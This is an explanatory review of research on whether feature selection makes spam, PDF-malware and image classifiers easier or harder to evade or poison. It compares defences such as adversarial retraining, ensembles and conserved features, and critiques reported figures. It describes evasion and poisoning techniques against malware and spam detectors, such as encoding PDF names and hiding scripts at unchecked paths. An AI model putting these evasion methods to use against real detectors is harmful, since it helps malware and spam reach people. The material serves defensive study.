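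| Next word | Accuracy | Changes needed | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 0.95 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| offer | 0.94 | 4 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.34 |
| cheap | 0.90 | 5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

With λ = 0, the method is an ordinary wrapper and picks "pills". With λ = 0.1, it picks "offer", which doubles the number of changes an attacker must make but lowers accuracy by one point. With λ = 0.5, it picks "cheap", and accuracy falls by five points. Zhang and colleagues use the largest λ that lowers the share of spam caught without an attack by no more than 1%, measured when the filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate email. They tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the spam data and chose 0.5.

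Step 3 is harder for a non-linear classifier, because the most useful change can depend on the changes already made. Zhang and colleagues use the gradient, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each feature, and run two searches for each malicious input. One starts from the malicious input and lowers its score until it passes as legitimate. The other starts from the nearest legitimate input and moves towards the malicious one for as long as it still passes. They keep whichever result is closer to the original malicious input. The second search helps because the first can get stuck where small changes don't affect the score. The method needs a classifier with a gradient, so it doesn't work for decision trees.

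This method takes a lot of computation. In each run of the spam experiment, Zhang and colleagues selected sets of every size from 1 to 499 words out of 500, which meant evaluating about 125,000 candidate sets. They trained and tested five classifiers for each set, on different parts of the data, so they had to attack more than 600,000 classifiers. They point out that selection usually happens offline, before the filter is in use, so the delay may not matter.

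To keep the computation manageable, Zhang and colleagues first cut their dictionary to 500 words with an ordinary filter method, which did not account for attackers. If the filter discarded a useful synonym, the wrapper could not restore it.

### Tests on spam and malicious PDF files

The spam experiment used the TREC 2007 collection, which has 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. In each of five runs, Zhang and colleagues drew 2,500 emails of each kind at random, then trained on half of the 5,000 and tested on the other half. They compared their method with ordinary forward selection, using a linear SVM and sets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. The attacker could change up to 20 words per email. In one version the attacker knew the classifier, and in the other they planned the attack on a surrogate trained on 500 emails.

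Without an attack, the ordinary method sometimes caught slightly more spam, but the difference was not statistically significant. Under attack, the new method caught significantly more at every set size, whatever the attacker knew. Both methods used the same number of words, so the improvement came from which words they kept. Even against the new method, an attacker who knew the selected words but had only a surrogate could get nearly every spam email through by changing up to 20 words.

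The second experiment was on detecting malicious PDF files. A PDF file consists of objects labelled with keywords, and each feature counts how often one of 114 keywords occurs. An attacker can easily add objects to a file, but removing them may break it, so the simulated attacker could add up to 50 keywords per file and remove none. The collection had 5,591 legitimate and 5,993 malicious files. In each of ten runs, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 files, trained a non-linear SVM on half of them and tested it on the rest. This time they set λ to 0.9 and used backward elimination.

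The new method again did better on average under attack and about equally well without one, but the evidence is weaker. When the attacker knew the classifier, only a few of the differences were statistically significant. When the attacker had a surrogate, the differences were significant for sets of 23, 46 and 68 keywords once the attacker could add more than three keywords. They were not significant for sets of 91, perhaps because two sets of 91 features chosen from the same 114 must share most of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the results varied more than in the spam experiment because the training sets were smaller and the classifier was non-linear.

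### A game between one defender and many attackers

The wrapper selects features first and leaves the weights to ordinary training. Li and Vorobeychik instead treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond to it. The defender chooses the weights w of a linear classifier. Each malicious email x in the training data represents a separate attacker, who responds by sending F(x; w), the lowest-cost version they can find that passes, or x itself if that version exceeds their cost budget. The defender minimises

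α Σ ℓ(−w·x) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(w·F(x; w)) + λ‖w‖₁,

where the first sum runs over legitimate emails and the second over malicious ones. The function ℓ is the hinge loss, ℓ(s) = max(0, 1 − s), and a positive score means spam. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much wrongly blocked email counts compared with missed spam. Because of the L1 penalty, the solution also determines which features the classifier uses.

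The attackers' emails change whenever the weights do. Li and Vorobeychik deal with this difficulty by listing possible attack emails. A yes-or-no variable for each attacker and each listed email records whether that attacker sends it, and constraints ensure that every attacker picks the one that takes the least effort among those that pass. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem for which software exists. But with thousands of attackers and every possible email on the list, the program would be far too large to solve.

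They therefore reduce the number of attackers by grouping the malicious emails into 100 clusters and using the average of each cluster as one attacker's ideal email. Error was already close to its lowest with 80 to 100 clusters.

They also build up the list of attacks gradually, starting with a few random ones. After solving the problem, they let each of the 100 attackers look for the email that best gets past the resulting classifier. They add these emails to the list and solve the problem again, stopping when the attackers find nothing new. If the first classifier relies on "pills", for example, the attackers will misspell it. The next classifier has to catch those emails too, so it may give more weight to "cheap" and "offer".

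Li and Vorobeychik tested the method on the Enron, Ling-spam and UCI data, first with a cost budget of 5 and 5 queries per attacker, then with a budget of 20 and 10 queries. In every case it had much lower error under attack than an ordinary SVM and two versions of an earlier game-based method. In 2018, they also compared it with an SVM that had an L-infinity penalty, which is recommended on theoretical grounds against sparse attacks. Their game-based method did significantly better.

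Here the L1 penalty limits overfitting while the simulated attackers provide the protection, so this does not contradict the finding that L1 penalties make sparse attacks easier. The simulated attackers are also more realistic than the attacker implied by an L-infinity penalty, since they change only malicious emails and each has its own budget. The comparison somewhat favours the game-based method, because the attackers in the test behaved like the ones in training.

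Li and Vorobeychik found that the classifiers used more features as the attacker's query budget grew. This makes sense, because an attacker with few queries often fails to find a small change that evades even a classifier that relies on a few words. With more queries, the attacker succeeds more often, and the defender's benefit from spreading the weight over additional words outweighs the increase in the L1 penalty.

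The method's main weakness is scale. According to a later paper by the same researchers and a colleague, it can handle only 10 to 30 features, so it can't be used to select from the thousands of words in a realistic spam filter.

### Retraining on successful attacks

That later paper, *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016), replaces the large optimisation problem with a simple loop. The defender trains a classifier in the usual way, then simulates an attack on it with each malicious training example. The defender adds any new altered examples to the training data, labelled malicious, and trains again. The loop ends when the attacks produce no new examples, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in the paper's experiments.

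When the loop ends, the total training loss is at least as high as the loss under attack on the training data. Suppose the loop has added two altered versions of a spam email, and the final classifier's losses on the original and the two versions are 0, 0.2 and 0.3. The training loss counts all three, so this email contributes 0.5. Since the loop has ended, the attacker's best response to the final classifier must be one of the three, so the loss under attack is at most 0.3. The same is true of every malicious email, so by minimising the total training loss, the defender lowers an upper limit on the total loss under attack.

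The limit may be far above the true loss if the loop has added many versions of each email. It also does not apply to new emails, so the classifier can still overfit. And it no longer holds if the defender removes altered examples or gives them less weight. A defender might want to do this because every round adds malicious examples and no legitimate ones.

A more serious problem is that the proof requires the simulated attacker to find the best evasion, which is often infeasible. Li and colleagues use a search that starts from several random points. From each one, it repeatedly picks a feature at random and changes it if that helps the attacker, stopping when the gains become negligible. In their tests, the chance of missing the best evasion fell quickly as they added starting points. They also proved a weaker version of the guarantee that allows for occasional misses.

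On Enron email with 30 features, retraining was nearly as good as the game-based method and much faster. Retraining also worked with 2,000 word features on Enron and with 784 pixels on handwritten digits, for logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network. The retrained classifiers remained very accurate almost regardless of how easily the attacker could make changes, whereas the ordinary ones did badly when changes were easy. On unmodified digits, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones and were sometimes better.

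Li and colleagues also tried the loop with a simulated attacker that imitated people, taken from Ke and colleagues' experiment with paid participants. An SVM retrained against this attacker caught significantly more of the participants' actual emails than an ordinary SVM did. This test is more convincing than one with another algorithm, but it was not fully independent, because the simulated attacker had learned from the same participants' edits.

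Retraining does not select features by itself, but it works with any training algorithm, so a defender could combine it with an L1 penalty. The added attacks would then influence which weights become zero. This would be a practical substitute for the game-based method when there are thousands of features.

### Ensembles that use different sets of features

A defender can train several classifiers on different sets of features and choose among them at random for each input, so that an attacker can't be sure which features matter. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a 2024 method that does this using Zhang and colleagues' approach to feature selection. The method saves the feature set after every selection step, trains an SVM on each set, and uses a random group of these SVMs for each decision. It made evasion significantly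 harder in tests on spam, malware and handwritten digits.

Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, propose a similar ensemble, RESSAP, which selects features without simulated attacks. They start from a trained classifier and give each feature two scores. Importance is how much accuracy falls when they shuffle the feature's values among the examples, as a share of the total for all features. Robustness is 1 minus the feature's share of the change in accuracy when they add a little random noise to each feature. The feature's resilience is the sum of the two scores.

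Half of the ensemble's classifiers use the features with the highest resilience, a quarter use the most important ones, and a quarter use the most robust ones. The feature sets range in size from a small fraction of the features to all of them. Each classifier trains on data with added noise, and a randomly chosen third of the classifiers decides each case.

Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues compared RESSAP with an SVM, and also removed one part of RESSAP at a time:

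| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 94.2% | 100% |
| RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.49% |
| Without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.45% |
| Without random choice of classifiers | 96.5% | 35.63% |
| Without added noise | 97.2% | 36.80% |

Feature selection made the largest difference. RESSAP also required more queries than the SVM in 78% of cases, compared with 61% without feature selection.

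These results come from one artificial dataset with 600 examples and 10 features, which Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect real applications. They have not yet compared RESSAP with other defences, so the results show only that RESSAP beats an unprotected SVM on an easy problem.

The resilience score can rank a useless feature above a useful one. The score equals 1 plus the feature's share of importance minus its share of sensitivity to noise. A feature that the classifier ignores has no share of either, so it scores 1, the average score. A useful feature with 30% of the importance and 35% of the sensitivity scores 0.95. Random noise is also a poor guide to what an attacker will do, because a spammer who removes "pills" from an email makes one large, deliberate change.

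The random choice of classifiers seems to add little protection, since it lowered the attack's success rate by only about three percentage points. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also reports that earlier ensembles of this kind were more vulnerable than their designers had claimed. The attack on RESSAP used a form of binary search, which can go wrong when the ensemble gives different answers for the same input. An attacker who repeated each query and took the most common answer might succeed more often.

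### Attacks on the selection itself

All these methods learn from training data that the attacker may be able to influence. For example, some spam filters retrain on emails that users have labelled, so a spammer with an account can add examples of their own. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) tested how much damage such tampering could do to linear models trained with LASSO (an L1 penalty), ridge regression (L2) or the elastic net, which combines both penalties.

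The experiment again used malicious PDF files, with the same kind of keyword counts and 114 features. In each of five runs, the defender had 300 training files and 5,000 test files. The attacker added up to 75 files, or 20% of the enlarged training set, and adjusted them one at a time to raise the trained model's error.

To see what happened to the selected features, Xiao and colleagues compared the *k* features with the largest weights before and after the attack. Their measure of agreement is

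(rd − k²) / (k(d − k)),

where *d* is the total number of features and *r* is how many appear in both sets. It is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they overlap only as much as two random sets would. For the top 30 of 114 keywords, a value of 0 means that about 8 are the same. LASSO's agreement fell almost to 0 when less than 5% of the training data was poisoned, which is at most 15 added files. With 20% poisoned, its error rose from about 2% to 20%.

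The attacker did not need the defender's training data, since files designed with a different sample of 300 did about as much damage. Adding random copies of training files with the wrong label did much less damage, so the attack depends on careful design and not just on bad labels. This may explain why Meymani and Razavi-Far found milder effects when they flipped the labels of 5% or 15% of a malware dataset. Feature reduction lessened the damage for some classifiers and made little difference for others, but some methods made it worse for random forests.

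Ridge regression resisted poisoning somewhat better than LASSO. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because it keeps more features and spreads the weight more evenly, so each training file has less influence on the ranking. The L1 penalty usually makes a model less sensitive to random variation in the data, but in their view it did not help here because the poisoned files all push the model in a direction the attacker has chosen, and a model with few features has little else to rely on.

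In this experiment the attacker only wanted to cause as many errors as possible. Xiao and colleagues also describe a less noticeable attack, which they did not test, where a spammer poisons the training data so that the filter does not select the words the spammer needs. The filter could then remain accurate on other email, and the spammer could send their ideal message unchanged.

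## Why do some studies find that fewer features are safer?

Most studies that find fewer features safer either measure attacks differently from other studies or assume a different attacker. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) compares the size of an attack with the largest attack possible on the features the classifier uses, which makes classifiers with fewer features look safer. Other studies test attackers who change many features slightly, and using fewer features can help against these attackers even without this comparison.

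### Attacks on classifiers with an L1 penalty

Bao and colleagues write that they "empirically disprove" the idea that feature selection weakens security. They trained logistic regression with an L1 penalty on three datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 pixels | 7,293 sevens and 6,958 nines |
| Ransomware | 232 frequencies of requests to other software | 828 ransomware and 942 benign programs |
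| PDF files | 114 keywords | 5,993 malicious and 5,951 benign files |

A stronger penalty leaves fewer features, so the experiment varied its strength to get classifiers of different sizes. Any tiny remaining weights were set to zero. In each of ten rounds, the classifiers trained on nine tenths of the data, and the attacker altered examples from the other tenth. The attacker knew the classifier and looked for the smallest change, measured by the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm, that would reverse its decision.

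They then divided the size of this change by

f^(1/p),

where *f* is the number of features the classifier uses and *p* identifies the norm. The divisor is f for L1, √f for L2 and 1 for L-infinity. Since every feature lies between 0 and 1, this is also the size of the largest possible change. The result, called the normalised distance, is therefore a share of the maximum. An attack with an L1 size of 2 has a normalised distance of 0.2 against ten features and 0.02 against a hundred.

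On the digits, the attacker needed three times as much raw L1 change to evade the full classifier as to evade one with 10 pixels. When the distances were normalised, the attacker instead needed more change to evade the 10-pixel classifier: 4 times as much under L1, 7 times as much under L2 and 10 times as much under L-infinity.

### Checking the figures

The raw and normalised results should agree once we allow for the divisor. The table compares the 10-pixel classifier with the full one:

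| Norm | Raw change needed | Effect of normalising | Expected result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1/3 as much | × 78.4 | 26 times | 4 times |
| L2 | Somewhat less | × 8.9 | Somewhat under 9 times | 7 times |
| L-infinity | See below | × 1 | Same as raw | 10 times |

Bao and colleagues write that feature selection decreases the raw L-infinity distance. This must be a slip, because they report that the normalised L-infinity distance rose tenfold, and the raw and normalised distances are the same number. They also say that L-infinity attacks showed the opposite effect from the other two kinds of attack.

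The L1 figures are also inconsistent, and it is not clear which is wrong. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning Systems through Dimensionality Reduction and Denoising* (Bao, 2018), an earlier student project on the same digits, gives increases of more than 10 times for normalised L1, 3 times for L2 and 40% for L-infinity. Bao attacked only sevens, which may explain some of the difference. In both works, a sparse attack needs less raw change when there are fewer pixels, while a dense attack needs more.

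The L-infinity result is the stronger evidence for using fewer features, because it does not depend on normalising. But the smaller classifiers also had a stronger L1 penalty, which helps against dense attacks regardless of the number of features, so the experiment can't separate the effect of dropping pixels from the effect of the penalty on the remaining weights.

Bao and colleagues also object that earlier studies used filter and wrapper methods, which often produce less accurate classifiers than embedded ones. This may be true, but their own embedded method shows the same decline in raw L1 distance. Bao's more useful objection is that Biggio and colleagues' 2014 spam experiment tested only four different numbers of words. Security could have peaked somewhere between or beyond them.

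### How much accuracy do the smaller classifiers lose?

To compare classifiers, Bao and colleagues average the three normalised distances into a security score. Their results, relative to the full classifiers, were approximately:

| Dataset | Features kept | Security score | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 of 784 | 2 times | 1.5% |
| Digits | 10 of 784 | 5 times | 4.5% |
| Ransomware | 50 of 232 | 2 times | Very little |
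| Ransomware | 10 of 232 | 3.5 times | 6% |
| PDF files | 10 of 114 | 1.7 times | 0.3% |

The score is an average of normalised distances, and dense attacks contribute the most to it. For a linear classifier with weights of 3 and 1 and an input 3 above the threshold, the dual norms from the earlier section give normalised distances of 0.5 for L1, 0.67 for L2 and 0.75 for L-infinity. The order is the same for any linear classifier, except that the three distances are equal when the weights have equal magnitude. Dense attacks also favour small classifiers the most, so a designer who expects sparse attacks should look at the L1 distance separately.

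### A share of the features or a number of changes?

Normalising reverses the comparison between the two spam filters from earlier. Two words out of three is a larger share than five out of ten, so the three-word filter looks safer, even though the spammer has fewer words to hide. As Demontis and colleagues note, an attacker facing word features aims to change as few of them as possible. Each changed word harms the spammer's message, and the length of the filter's word list doesn't affect how much.

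The same reversal would occur in Biggio and colleagues' experiment, where every spam email got through after 30 to 50 changes. Even if the 1,000-word filter needed 30 changes and the 20,000-word filter needed 50, those changes would amount to 3% and 0.25% of each filter's words. By the normalised measure, the smaller filter would be twelve times as secure.

A designer could also lower the normalised distance without helping the attacker. If the designer adds 990 words with weights close to zero to a 10-word filter, the smallest change that evades the filter stays almost the same, but its normalised L1 distance falls by a factor of about 100.

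In the most extreme case, from Bao's project, the PDF classifier with the highest security score used a single keyword and was around 93% accurate. To evade it, an attacker had to change only that keyword, but had to move its value by more than 40% of its range. Evading the full classifier took less than 10% of the maximum change.

A relative measure is sometimes right. Bao and colleagues took the divisor from work by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues on keeping the signal-to-noise ratio constant as the number of inputs varies. If you double the height and width of a digital photograph, a scratch of the same apparent size covers four times as many pixels. Dividing by the number of pixels correctly makes the two scratches count as equal.

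Feature selection is different because the discarded features are still in the input. A classifier may use only 10 pixels of a digit, but a person sees all 784. An attacker who changes two of the 10 has altered 20% of what the classifier uses and about 0.3% of what the person sees. The second figure matters to an attacker who needs the digit to remain readable. If changes are measured as a share of all 784 pixels for both classifiers, the comparison gives the same result as the raw figures.

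### Are larger relative changes easier to detect?

Bao and colleagues argue that the relative measure matters because changing a large share of the features makes an input look unusual. A separate detector might then catch the attack even if the classifier misses it.

To test this, they used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that measures how much two sets of inputs differ. They compared ordinary training examples with ordinary test examples to get a baseline for natural variation, then compared the training examples with attacked ones. On the digits, the second discrepancy was 10 to 100 times the baseline, and the gap widened as the number of pixels fell.

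However, the baseline grew at roughly the same rate. In a hypothetical example, cutting the number of features might raise the baseline from 0.001 to 0.01 and the value for attacks from 0.05 to 0.5. The gap grows tenfold, but attacks remain at 50 times the baseline. A detector has to distinguish attacks from natural variation, so a gap that grows only in proportion to that variation doesn't make detection easier.

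Part of the growth comes from the formula. Bao and colleagues measure the similarity of two inputs x and z as

x·z / (‖x‖₁ ‖z‖₁).

For two identical, evenly grey images, the formula gives 1/f, where f is the number of features. Going from all 784 pixels to ten therefore raises the scale of the statistic from 1/784 to 1/10, or about 78-fold, even without an attack. The formula was chosen to reduce distortions from the number of features, but it seems to introduce one.

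With this formula, the statistic also compares only the averages of the two sets, after rescaling each input. It can show that a large batch of attacked inputs is unusual, but a spam filter has to judge each email separately. Bao and colleagues did not build a detector or test attacks designed to evade one. They cite Carlini and Wagner, who defeated most of the detectors they examined by designing attacks for them. Muñoz-González makes a similar point about defences in general in his lecture slides. Even if detection worked better on a few features, a defender could run the detector on those features and let the classifier use more.

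### Features the designer never included

Bao and colleagues distinguish feature representation, the choice of what to measure, from feature selection, which removes measurements that the training data show to be irrelevant or redundant. In their view, a spammer who writes "prof1t" for "profit" exploits a poor representation. If the representation is reasonable, they expect the features that selection removes to be of little use to an attacker.

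Removing features can plausibly make a classifier safer when those features are irrelevant. One illustration uses artificial data in which only the first of two features differs between the classes. One SVM was trained on both features and another on the first alone, with ten examples per class. The SVM trained on both fitted chance patterns in the useless feature, which tilted its boundary in a way an attacker could exploit. In 20 repetitions, Bao found that the boundaries varied drastically with both features but stayed close to the true one with only the useful feature. More training data would also have reduced the tilt.

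Removing redundant features, however, can create a gap that the full feature set did not have. If selection keeps "money" and drops "cash", as in the earlier example, a spammer can switch to "cash", which works about as well but is no longer a feature. The experiment could not reveal this problem because its attacks changed only the features that the classifier used.

Bao and colleagues also suggest asymmetrical selection, which drops only features that indicate benign inputs. In the five-word filter, dropping "meeting" and "thanks" would leave a spammer with no harmless words to add. Bao tried a version that trains a classifier, finds the features with negative weights, removes those with the least mutual information with the label, and trains again. On the digits, some positive weights became negative in the second training, which undid some of the intended benefit. The resulting classifiers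 were generally less accurate than ones that had lost features at random, except on ransomware, where they were generally more accurate.

### A sparse attacker who chooses at random

*On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (Wang, Liu and Chawla, 2014) concludes that L1 regularisation is the best defence against sparse attacks, which contradicts the theory and experiments that favour even weights. A longer version of the work, *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2018), reaches the same conclusion.

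These studies reasonably assume that an attacker prefers to change only a few features, since a spammer, for example, wants the message to keep looking like spam to its readers. Earlier models let the attacker change every feature. A news item from Liu's university, UTS (2015), describes a case from the 2014 paper in which adding one dot to an image of a 7 made a standard SVM read it as a 9.

Bao and colleagues list the paper among those that find feature selection harmful, although its recommendation favors it. According to Bao's project, the recommendation is based on an experiment in which the researchers trained classifiers with L1 and L2 penalties on Spambase, a public collection of spam data. For each spam email, the attacker picked 20% of the features at random and multiplied each one by 1 − δ if its weight was positive or by 1 + δ if it was negative. Features with zero weight were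 left alone. As δ increased, the L1 classifier's performance declined more gradually than the L2 classifier's.

Bao objects that an attacker who knows the weights would not choose features at random. Random choices also waste part of the attacker's budget on features with zero weight, and a sparse classifier has many of these. Without an unpenalized classifier for comparison, it is also hard to tell how much protection the L1 penalty gives.

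The random choice probably explains why the result differs from the theory. Changing feature *j* lowers the score by δ|wⱼ|xⱼ, so changing a random 20% of the features lowers it on average by

0.2 × δ × Σ |wⱼ|xⱼ.

This has the same effect as changing every feature by one fifth as much. Although the attack is called sparse, on average it acts like a dense one, and an L1 penalty is the right defence against dense attacks.

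For example, consider an email with ten features, all equal to 1, and two classifiers that both put it equally far above the threshold. One has two weights of 3 and eight of 0, and the other has ten weights of 1. An attacker who changes two features has these effects:

| Attacker's choice | Two weights of 3 | Ten weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, on average | Lowers score by 1.2δ | Lowers score by 2δ |
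| Largest weights | Lowers score by 6δ | Lowers score by 2δ |

The sparse classifier does better against random choices and much worse against deliberate ones.

### Removing principal components

In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) give better evidence that reduction can help. They reduced the inputs to the principal components that vary most, trained a classifier on those components, and measured attacks in the original input space, so their comparison does not depend on dividing by the number of features.

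With 80 components, the average L2 change an attack needed rose from 0.16 to 0.95. The accuracy loss was small, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as both 0.22% and 1.2% in the text and as a fall from 91.52% to 90.64% in a table. The tests covered handwritten digits and phone motion-sensor data. Bao summarises the main results as attacks succeeding about half as often, but a convolutional network gained little.

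Fewer features can be safer because classifiers often give large weights to directions in which ordinary data hardly vary. Suppose two neighbouring pixels nearly always have the same value. A classifier with weights of 5 and −4 gives ordinary images almost the same scores as one with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, because both pairs of weights add up to 1. But if an attacker raises the first pixel by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, the first classifier's score rises by 0.9. The second classifier's score doesn't change, and no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can move it by more than 0.1.

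Principal component analysis removes this weakness by keeping the pixels' average and discarding their difference. Every pixel can still affect the score, whereas feature selection makes the classifier ignore any change to the pixels it drops. An L2 penalty would also shrink the weight on the difference, since that weight does little to reduce the training error. A designer may therefore be able to get part of the benefit without reducing the number of features.

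Bhagoji and colleagues also tested anti-whitening, which keeps all the components but exaggerates the differences in their variance. Components with little variance become even smaller, so the attacker has to change the input more to exploit them. This again suggests that the protection comes from limiting the classifier's reliance on those components, and that dropping them is only one way to do so.

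Any benefit to a spam filter is less clear. A rare misspelling such as "che4p" contributes little to the variance of the data, so the analysis may discard most of its effect on the score. A spammer also adds or removes whole words, a much larger change than a slight shift in a pixel.

### Four methods on malware data

Meymani and Razavi-Far compared four ordinary reduction methods on a malware dataset with more than 11,000 samples, over 260 features and 16 classes. The methods were:

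- principal component analysis;
- permutation importance, which shuffles each feature's values and keeps the features whose shuffling lowers accuracy most;
- recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly trains a model and removes the least important features;
- mutual information between each feature and the label.

They combined each method with five classifiers, and attacked them with poisoned training data and with changes to the test data. For the test-time attacks, they looked at whether reduction made the loss of accuracy smaller or larger:

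| Classifier | Principal components | Permutation importance | Recursive elimination | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Decision tree | Smaller | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Random forest | Larger | Depends on attack strength | Mostly larger | Depends on attack strength |
| Neural network | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Nearest neighbours | Larger | Depends on attack strength | Larger under the weak attack | Smaller |

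Where the result depended on attack strength, reduction helped against the strong attack and hurt against the weak one. Principal components and recursive elimination did worse on a second measure, which weights the 16 classes equally. Meymani and Razavi-Far conclude that no method helps in every case, although permutation importance and mutual information were the most consistent. They do not state how many features each method kept, so a defender can learn little from the results about whether to keep 50 or 200.

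The test-time attack was also unusually weak. The attacker tried 1,000 numbers within a limit of 0.25 or 0.5 standard deviations, chose the one that harmed the classifiers most on average, and added it to every feature of every test sample. In a linear classifier, the effects of this shift on features with positive and negative weights partly cancel out. The weights in the five-word filter add up to 3, so adding 0.1 to every feature moves the score by 0.3. An attacker who could choose whether to add or subtract 0.1 for each feature could move it by 1.1.

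Because positive and negative weights cancel under this attack, testing with it can even lead to the wrong conclusion about feature reduction. If the designer drops "meeting", which has a weight of −3, the remaining weights add up to 6, so the effect of adding 0.1 to every feature doubles to 0.6 and the filter looks more vulnerable. Under the stronger dense attack, the filter looks less vulnerable after the same change, because the effect falls from 1.1 to 0.8.

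The comparison also depends on what Meymani and Razavi-Far call the mitigation score:

(clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) before reduction − (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) after reduction.

A positive score means that the attack lowers accuracy by less after feature reduction, but this can happen because clean accuracy has fallen. If a classifier goes from 90% clean and 60% under attack to 70% clean and 50% under attack, the drop shrinks from 30 points to 20 and the score is +10, although the new classifier is less accurate both with and without the attack. A classifier that gave every file the same label would lose nothing under attack and score +30. Meymani and Razavi-Far say that the score measures relative robustness, not overall performance, so a designer also needs to compare accuracy under attack before and after reduction.

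## Should a defender drop the features an attacker can change easily?

Dropping features that an attacker can easily change often makes a classifier harder to evade, but it also discards evidence that would have caught attackers who don't bother to change them. Ordinary feature selection removes features that predict little, so it may keep ones that are easy to change. Such a feature may predict well until attackers start changing it, so accuracy on clean data doesn't reveal the risk of relying on it.

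### Useful features that cost almost nothing to change

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of whether a PDF file names an author. A missing name can be a strong sign of malware simply because attackers are lazy, but they can fill one in within seconds once they have a reason to.

Under Lowd and Meek's cost function, a feature's safe weight is proportional to the cost of changing it, so a defender should drop a feature that costs nothing to change. But this reasoning assumes that every attacker responds to the classifier. Suppose a defender compares two detectors:

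| Detector | Unaltered malware caught | Altered malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| With the author feature | 95% | 50% |
| Without it | 90% | 80% |

If a share *p* of the malware comes from attackers who adapt, the detector with the feature catches 95 − 45*p* percent of the malware and the detector without it catches 90 − 10*p* percent. The defender should drop the feature if *p* is above one seventh, or about 14%, and keep it otherwise.

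### Features that an attack needs

Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone would stop the attack from working. They looked for conserved features in PDF malware by taking files apart:

1. Delete each object in a malicious file in turn, then open the result in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what the file does. If the file still behaves maliciously, the feature for that object is not conserved.
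2. Replace each remaining object with one from a benign file and test again.
3. Combine the results from many files. Discard a feature if the files that worked without it outnumber those that needed it by at least three to one.

They did this for three detectors whose features are each either present or absent in a file. SL2013 checks for 6,087 paths through a PDF file's internal structure, and 8 of them were conserved. Hidost, a later version that merges similar paths, had 7 conserved features out of 961. PDFRate, which uses a file's content and metadata, had 4 out of 135.

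One conserved path, /OpenAction/JS, leads to a script that runs when someone opens the file. Another, /Pages, helps embedded scripts to work, but benign files may contain it too. A statistical method may drop a feature that is equally common in both classes, because it doesn't help tell them apart. When Tong and colleagues used an L1 penalty to cut SL2013 to eight features, only three of the eight conserved features remained. To retain all eight, they had to keep 510 features.

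### Simplified attacks and realizable ones

Many simulated attacks change feature values directly, without checking that a file with those values could exist or would still do harm. A realizable attack changes the file itself, which must still work afterwards. Tong and colleagues tested whether training a detector against attacks on feature values protects it from realizable attacks.

Their main realizable attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF file. It keeps the most promising versions, changes them again, and uses a sandbox to check that they remain malicious. It needs to know only the detector's scores. In the 2019 version of the paper, the share of 100 malicious files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector was:

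| Detector | Original | Retrained on feature-level attacks | Same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, present-or-absent features | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

The feature-level attacks were good enough for PDFRate but left large gaps for SL2013 and Hidost. Hidost merges paths partly to make evasion harder, but the original Hidost did worse than SL2013, so having fewer, broader features did not in itself protect it.

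For the fourth column, the simulated attacker could alter any feature except the conserved ones. Ruling out changes to 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features raised its result from 62% to 87%, probably because the unrestricted attacker often removed the script that makes a file dangerous. Retraining on those examples teaches a detector to recognise malware that couldn't work, and to rely less on evidence that a real attacker has to leave in place.

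Retraining on EvadeML gave the best result for SL2013 in this test, but the robustness did not carry over to other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, evaded most of the EvadeML-trained detectors every time but never evaded those trained with conserved features fixed. PDFRate with present-or-absent features, which EvadeML could not evade, was quite vulnerable to an attack that makes malicious files resemble benign ones.

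### Why not use only the conserved features?

A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features also stopped every EvadeML attack, but it was much worse at telling unmodified malware from benign files. When it wrongly flagged 4% of benign files, it missed 11% of unmodified malware. A detector that only checked whether a file contained JavaScript missed 14% at the same false alarm rate.

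Tong and colleagues also evaded a detector that used only four features, all of them conserved. PDF files allow a name such as /JavaScript to be written as character codes, and the software that extracted PDFRate's features did not decode them. Rewriting seven names this way got every test file past the detector. The version that used all 135 features, retrained with the conserved ones fixed, still caught 98%.

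Another attack hid malicious scripts in benign files, at paths that SL2013 and Hidost did not check. SL2013's designers kept only the most common paths in a collection of 658,763 files, so an attacker could use a rarer one. The script was still essential to the attack, but the detectors had no feature for its path.

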